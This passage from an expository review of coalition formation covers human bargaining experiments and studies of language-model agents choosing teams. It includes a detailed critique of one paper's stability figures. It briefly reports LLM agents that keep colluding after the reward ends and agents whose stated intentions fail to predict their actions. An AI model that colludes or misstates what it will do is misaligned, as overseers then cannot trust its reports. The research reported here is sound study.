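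Sawa's myopic agents also drift towards equal shares, but they do so because they make errors. In the laboratory, people shared partly because they expected to need one another's support again. Equal shares alone therefore don't confirm the theory that errors produce them.

The bargaining rules affect how often everyone ends up in one team, called the grand coalition. *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) compared structured bargaining procedures with semi-structured versions of the same bargaining. The structured procedures were designed so that players who reason perfectly would receive their Shapley values on average. The grand coalition formed significantly more often in the semi-structured versions, and the outcomes were more efficient. A procedure that produces the intended result in theory may therefore do worse in practice than a less structured one.

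### When any two of three can do the job

Three workers, any two of whom can earn 90 euros, have an empty core. A 2025 online experiment, *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, used a game with the same structure. Its 726 participants played in 242 groups of three, each running a transport company. The companies had weights of 4, 3 and 2, and a coalition needed a total weight of at least 5. Any two companies could reach 5 and none could alone, so the largest had no more options than the smallest.

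The theory does not predict which company will end up outside the coalition. In the experiment, people's measured tendency to see a situation from another's point of view predicted their success, but prompting them to do so did not. Most models of coalition formation leave out such differences in negotiating skill.

Real strength can even be a disadvantage if partners can reopen the deal later. Suppose two of three companies can form a team, and the larger partner can demand a bigger share after they agree on a split. The two smaller companies then have a reason to team up with each other, even if the largest offers either of them more at first. *Too Big to Prevail* predicted that a player could suffer from being too strong in this way, and its laboratory experiment confirmed this. A purely myopic player would accept the larger initial offer, so the result is evidence of at least some foresight.

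### Few people join when outsiders benefit too

Heitzig's country C gained by staying outside an agreement while the others cut their emissions. The gain from staying outside limits the size of a team, as a small example shows. Five players can each contribute 1 euro to a common project, and each euro contributed pays every player 0.40 euros. Team members contribute only if this benefits the team as a whole, which requires at least three members. Outsiders contribute nothing.

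| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | – | 5.00 |

A team of three is stable. If a member left, the other two would stop contributing, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.20 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 1.20 to 0.60. The players therefore get 3 euros in total, although they could get 5.

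*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* tested this kind of theory in the laboratory and confirmed its pessimistic conclusion. Only a few players formed a coalition when the rules required members to fully account for the benefits they gave one another. People were apparently unwilling to give up the advantage of staying outside for the good of the group.

### Six language-model agents choose teams

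*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applied hedonic games directly to language models. It used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, in 2024 versions that are several generations behind current models. Each agent had scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic.

In each episode, the agents received a question and then decided, round by round, whether to stay in their team or join another. One agent could move per round. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. The experiment had 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods.

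Four of the methods differed in how they asked the agents for their preferences. One asked directly, while chain-of-thought had the agents reason step by step first. Self-consistency took the majority answer from several such chains of reasoning. The new method, Coalition-of-Thought, told the agents to consider each team's skills and gaps, likely performance, coordination overhead, and resulting value per member. For comparison, one method assigned agents to teams at random, and another, called greedy, had each agent join the team with the highest immediate value per member.

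Guo and colleagues counted 73.2% of episodes as Nash stable with Coalition-of-Thought, 58.4% with chain-of-thought and 41.8% with the plain prompt. They conclude that consistent choices matter more for stability than optimal ones. An agent that always prefers the same mediocre team will stay in it, but one that keeps switching preferences will disrupt everyone else, even if its judgement is better.

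They support this with a lower bound on the probability of a Nash-stable outcome:

p^K × q^(N−K) × γ.

N is the number of decisions the agents face, and K is how many of these are close calls. An agent asked the same question twice gives the same answer with probability p on a close call and q on an easy one. The last factor, γ, is the probability that agents who never change their minds reach a stable partition. With p = 0.86, q = 0.98, 5 close calls among 15 decisions and γ = 0.90, the bound is

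0.86^5 × 0.98^10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The table applies the same formula to the other methods, changing only p.

| Method | Consistency p | Lower bound | Episodes counted as stable | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random teams | – | – | 28.3% | 0.58 |
| Plain prompt | 0.64 | 8% | 41.8% | 0.72 |
| Greedy | 0.71 | 13% | 52.1% | 0.69 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.74 | 16% | 58.4% | 0.75 |
| Self-consistency | 0.79 | 23% | 62.7% | 0.77 |
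| Coalition-of-Thought | 0.86 | 35% | 73.2% | 0.81 |

### Why the bound confirms little

Every observed rate is well above its lower bound. But a lower bound of 35% is compatible with any rate from 35% to 100%, so an observed rate of 73.2% is weak evidence for the theory behind the bound.

Even the 35% bound depends on the experiment it is supposed to predict, because Guo and colleagues took γ = 0.90 from their own results, as the share of consistent episodes that ended in stability. Their theoretical formula gives a γ of only 0.38, which lowers the bound to about 15%. The formula uses the smallest difference in payoff between two teams an agent could join, which they put at 0.08. But under their published payoff rule, agent 1 gets 0.190 in a pair with agent 4 and 0.185 in a pair with agent 3, a difference of 0.005. With that difference, the formula gives a γ of about 0.03, and the bound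 falls to about 1%.

The rates do rise with consistency, almost in a straight line, but so does the quality of the agents' choices, measured by how well their preferences match the calculated values. Consistency rises from 0.64 with the plain prompt to 0.86 with Coalition-of-Thought, and quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71. The correlation between consistency and quality is above 0.99 across the five methods that record preferences, so the comparison cannot show which of the two matters.

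Guo and colleagues also varied temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, without changing the prompt. At the highest temperature they tried, consistency fell to 0.51 and the stability rate to 41.5%, but quality also fell, to 0.55. When all six agents used the same model, the Claude group was stable slightly more often than the GPT-4 group (81.2% against 78.5%), although it was slightly less consistent.

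Consistency alone doesn't guarantee stability. The three agents who keep changing partners are consistent, and Guo and colleagues give another example, much like the strong and the weak worker under equal shares.

### Every agent would do best alone

The published payoff rule gives a team the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost:

v(S) = (best mathematics + best facts + best logic)/3 − 0.15 × |S|^1.3.

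The members divide this value equally. Agent 1 has scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76. Alone, it gets the average of these minus a coordination cost of 0.15, or about 0.57. Agent 4 has scores of 0.59, 0.81 and 0.71, so the best scores in a pair of the two are 0.68, 0.81 and 0.76. Pairing raises the average only from 0.72 to 0.75 but raises the coordination cost to 0.37, so each agent gets about 0.19.

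| Team | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Team value | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.723 | 0.150 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| Agent 6 alone | 0.663 | 0.150 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Agents 1 and 4 | 0.750 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.190 |
| Agents 1, 4 and 5 | 0.760 | 0.626 | 0.134 | 0.045 |
| All six | 0.760 | 1.541 | −0.781 | −0.130 |

Agents 1 and 4 are the best possible pair, and agents 1, 4 and 5 are the best possible trio. Teams of four or more always have a negative value. No team's average score exceeds 0.76, so nobody in a team that large can get more than about 0.19, while even agent 6, the weakest, gets 0.51 alone.

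Every agent in a team of two or more would therefore gain by leaving, so the partition with everyone alone is the only Nash-stable one. It also has the highest total value of all 203 partitions, 3.29, so stability and efficiency do not conflict.

Changing the coordination cost would not alter this. Even with no coordination cost, nobody in a pair could get more than 0.38, while every agent would get at least 0.66 alone, because a second member adds little to the team's best scores but takes half the value.

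### What the percentages can mean

The agents in the experiment did not behave as if these were their payoffs. Under the published rule, the only Nash stable partition leaves all six agents alone, which makes six teams, but they ended in 2.8 teams on average. Every other partition has at least one team, so if a share x of episodes ended with everyone alone, the average was at least 6x + (1 − x). An average of 2.8 therefore means that at most about 36% of episodes ended in the Nash stable partition, less than half of the 73.2% that Guo and colleagues counted.

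The results for the comparison methods don't fit the rule either. A greedy agent that calculated its payoff would immediately go off alone, so all the greedy episodes should have been stable, but only 52.1% were. A partition drawn at random from the 203 possible partitions would be stable 0.5% of the time, but the random teams passed the stability test in 28.3% of episodes.

The test itself probably explains this. Guo and colleagues judged whether a partition was stable by asking each agent whether it would prefer each alternative, rather than by calculating the payoffs. They asked every question three times and took the majority answer. The Coalition-of-Thought prompt also asks the agents to estimate performance and coordination costs for themselves, and their estimates can be far from what the published rule gives.

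In an episode that Guo and colleagues present as a success, agent 1 starts alone and joins agents 2 and 3 because it expects the team's coverage of the necessary skills to improve from 0.72 to 0.83. Under the published rule, its payoff falls from 0.57 to 0.04. Such mistakes are not close calls, because every agent's payoff alone in this episode exceeds its payoff in any team by at least 0.33. Guo and colleagues estimate that the models reliably recognise the better team when the difference is more than 0.14 to 0.22, depending on the model.

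The 73.2% is therefore best read as the share of episodes that ended with agents who, when asked, said they would rather stay. This also explains part of the link between consistency and stability, because an episode ends when the agents say they don't want to move, and agents who repeat that answer when asked again pass the test.

That is the right thing to measure for some purposes. If a system moves agents between teams whenever they ask, their stated preferences determine how long its teams last, and a more structured prompt may make the teams last longer. The increase in accuracy from 0.72 to 0.81 is also useful, since the correct answers don't depend on the agents' stated preferences. But the experiment does not show that self-interested language models usually reach Nash-stable teams.

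It is also unclear which games produced the figures. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (May 2026), attributes the same three percentages to a set of games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. The paper attributes them to games with six agents and gives different rates for four agents (82.3%) and eight (64.8%). The thesis also uses a different lower bound, which is 1 minus the sum of the agents' error probabilities. With the thesis's estimated error rate of 0.157 for GPT-4, this bound is at most 6% for six agents and negative for seven or more.

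### Do newer models act in their own interest?

Language models don't earn wages, so an experiment has to give them something to gain. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), current models in a fictitious environment had to earn credits to pay for their own upkeep. They consistently preferred more credits to fewer, other things being equal.

Language-model agents do not always pursue payoffs in games that involve cooperation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game where players contribute to a common fund and may all lose if the total is too low. Most models gave roughly a fair share whatever the risk, even when there was none. When their partners' behaviour meant that any contribution would lose money, the best reply was to give nothing, but no model did so. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Mäs and Nax found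 that 96% of people's decisions were best replies, but given these results, that finding does not carry over to language models in this kind of game.

Votes on concrete offers produced behaviour much closer to theory. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them proposed a plan and all three voted. In games with GPT-4.1 where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at the expense of one group. When all three had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups.

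Ali then ran 60 games under the unanimity rule with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In each game, two copies of the proposer each made an offer, one with extra information and one without. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped every group. Each of the other 83 offers would have left one group with fewer points, and that group's representative always voted no. The representatives voted just as the theory's myopic agents would, and the veto protected them as it should.

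The language model's difficulty was finding an offer that would pass. Two of the four possible plans helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have succeeded about half the time. The language model succeeded in only 6 of 60 games. When it could see how many groups would gain under each plan, it succeeded in 31, about as often as random choice would. Most theoretical models avoid this difficulty by assuming that agents find every improving move, or that random proposals eventually include it.

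### When models stay and when they leave

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, in groups with arbitrary names, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. The agents divided points among one another for ten rounds and could then change groups under various conditions.

In one test, three groups of four agents started with very different wealth, and every agent received a free offer to switch groups. With eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, no agent accepted, and with six more, at most 10% did. Refusing could be consistent with self-interest, because agents kept their own wealth wherever they went and so gained nothing from the move itself. Rich agents also favoured their own groups less than poor agents did. With GPT-4.1, for example, rich agents gave 1.2 points out of 10 more to a member than to an outsider,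 while poor agents gave 5.5 more. A poor agent that moved to a richer group could therefore have expected less support.

An invitation from the richest other group had a much larger effect on some models. It led 93% of GPT-4o agents to move, but at most 3% on several stronger OpenAI models and at most 2% on the Claude models. In a hedonic game, an invitation to a team that is already open does not affect an agent's choice.

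Agents did leave when their own group treated them badly. In a version with three groups, they could give up 3 of their 10 points to switch. When two members of an agent's group had targeted it and the rest had gone along, at least 92% of agents switched on 14 of the 15 models. Without such treatment, no agents switched on 13 models.

The agents' statements predicted their actions poorly. When a rival group had mistreated their group, agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra never said they would leave, but all of them left once they could pay to do so. Across the models tested, most agents that left joined the neutral third group. This is another reason to be cautious about tests that judge a team's stability by asking its members.

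### Memory, habit and partners never tried

Boehmer and colleagues assume that resentment never fades with time, and Chen's results roughly fit this. On six of the seven models for which Chen reports long-run ratings, agents who had been mistreated by their own group rated themselves little or no closer to it after fifteen uneventful rounds. But their attachment could recover if the group responded to the mistreatment. On 14 of 15 models, the most effective response was a public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group, ahead of an apology or the return of the points.

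After moving to a new group, agents on 14 of 15 models also gave more to strangers from that group than to strangers from their old one. A hedonic game with fixed preferences does not include this change in whom agents favour. An agent that might have wanted to return when it first moved may later not want to, which could make teams more stable than its original preferences suggest.

These effects depend on the prompt's wording, especially for smaller models. With GPT-4.1 mini, shared history raised favouritism by 3.8 points under the original prompt but had no effect under a plain-prose version of it.

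Language models can also settle on a partner too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose which of two peers to give a task to over 50 rounds, and had to learn from experience which was better. In 30 runs, the agents usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even though in many runs it was the worse one. A standard learning algorithm mostly chose the better peer but occasionally tried the other.

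A worker who never tries a newcomer gets stuck in the same way, but these agents had less reason to. With 50 rounds to play, they would have lost little by trying a few other partners early, and they could have benefited in many later rounds. A stable pair of such agents may result only from chance in the early rounds.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of agents often kept cooperating after the reward for it ended, but not after both had lost their memory of working together.

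### Agents that work on the same project

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 Claude agents that had to form teams and build a computer game. Agents based on older models worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and few ended up in the finished project. Agents based on newer models completed much more of their work, mostly because each kept to its own files. Working separately avoids conflicts, but it also means that agents gain little from being in a team. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

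Anthropic also found that identical agents in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their part of the project the same name. Many proofs of convergence assume that agents move one at a time. If a team has room for one more member and ten identical agents decide to join it at once, each has made a good choice given what it saw, but all ten may regret it. The robots in GRAPE use random numbers to decide whose move counts, and language-model agents may need something similar.

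Some systems already let agents reorganise their teams while they work. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents that run scientific experiments discuss which lines of research look promising and write the list of teams themselves. The discussion ends when a majority vote to stop. A new list can merge, split or close teams and move agents between them. The system shows that language models can re-form teams during a task. Because these agents share a goal, it does not show whether agents with competing interests would agree on the teams.

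Other proposals have a central program choose the team. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) suggests adding an agent only if its expected contribution exceeds its cost. In a simulation with eight candidates, this rule used about two agents per task and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result, compared with 38.8% when all eight took part. Its performance fell as low as 66% when agents' contributions did not have diminishing returns or when the program's estimates were inaccurate. The simulation used artificial data instead of real language models, and it fixed each team before work began. Eslami sketches, but does not test, a version in which teams change during a task.
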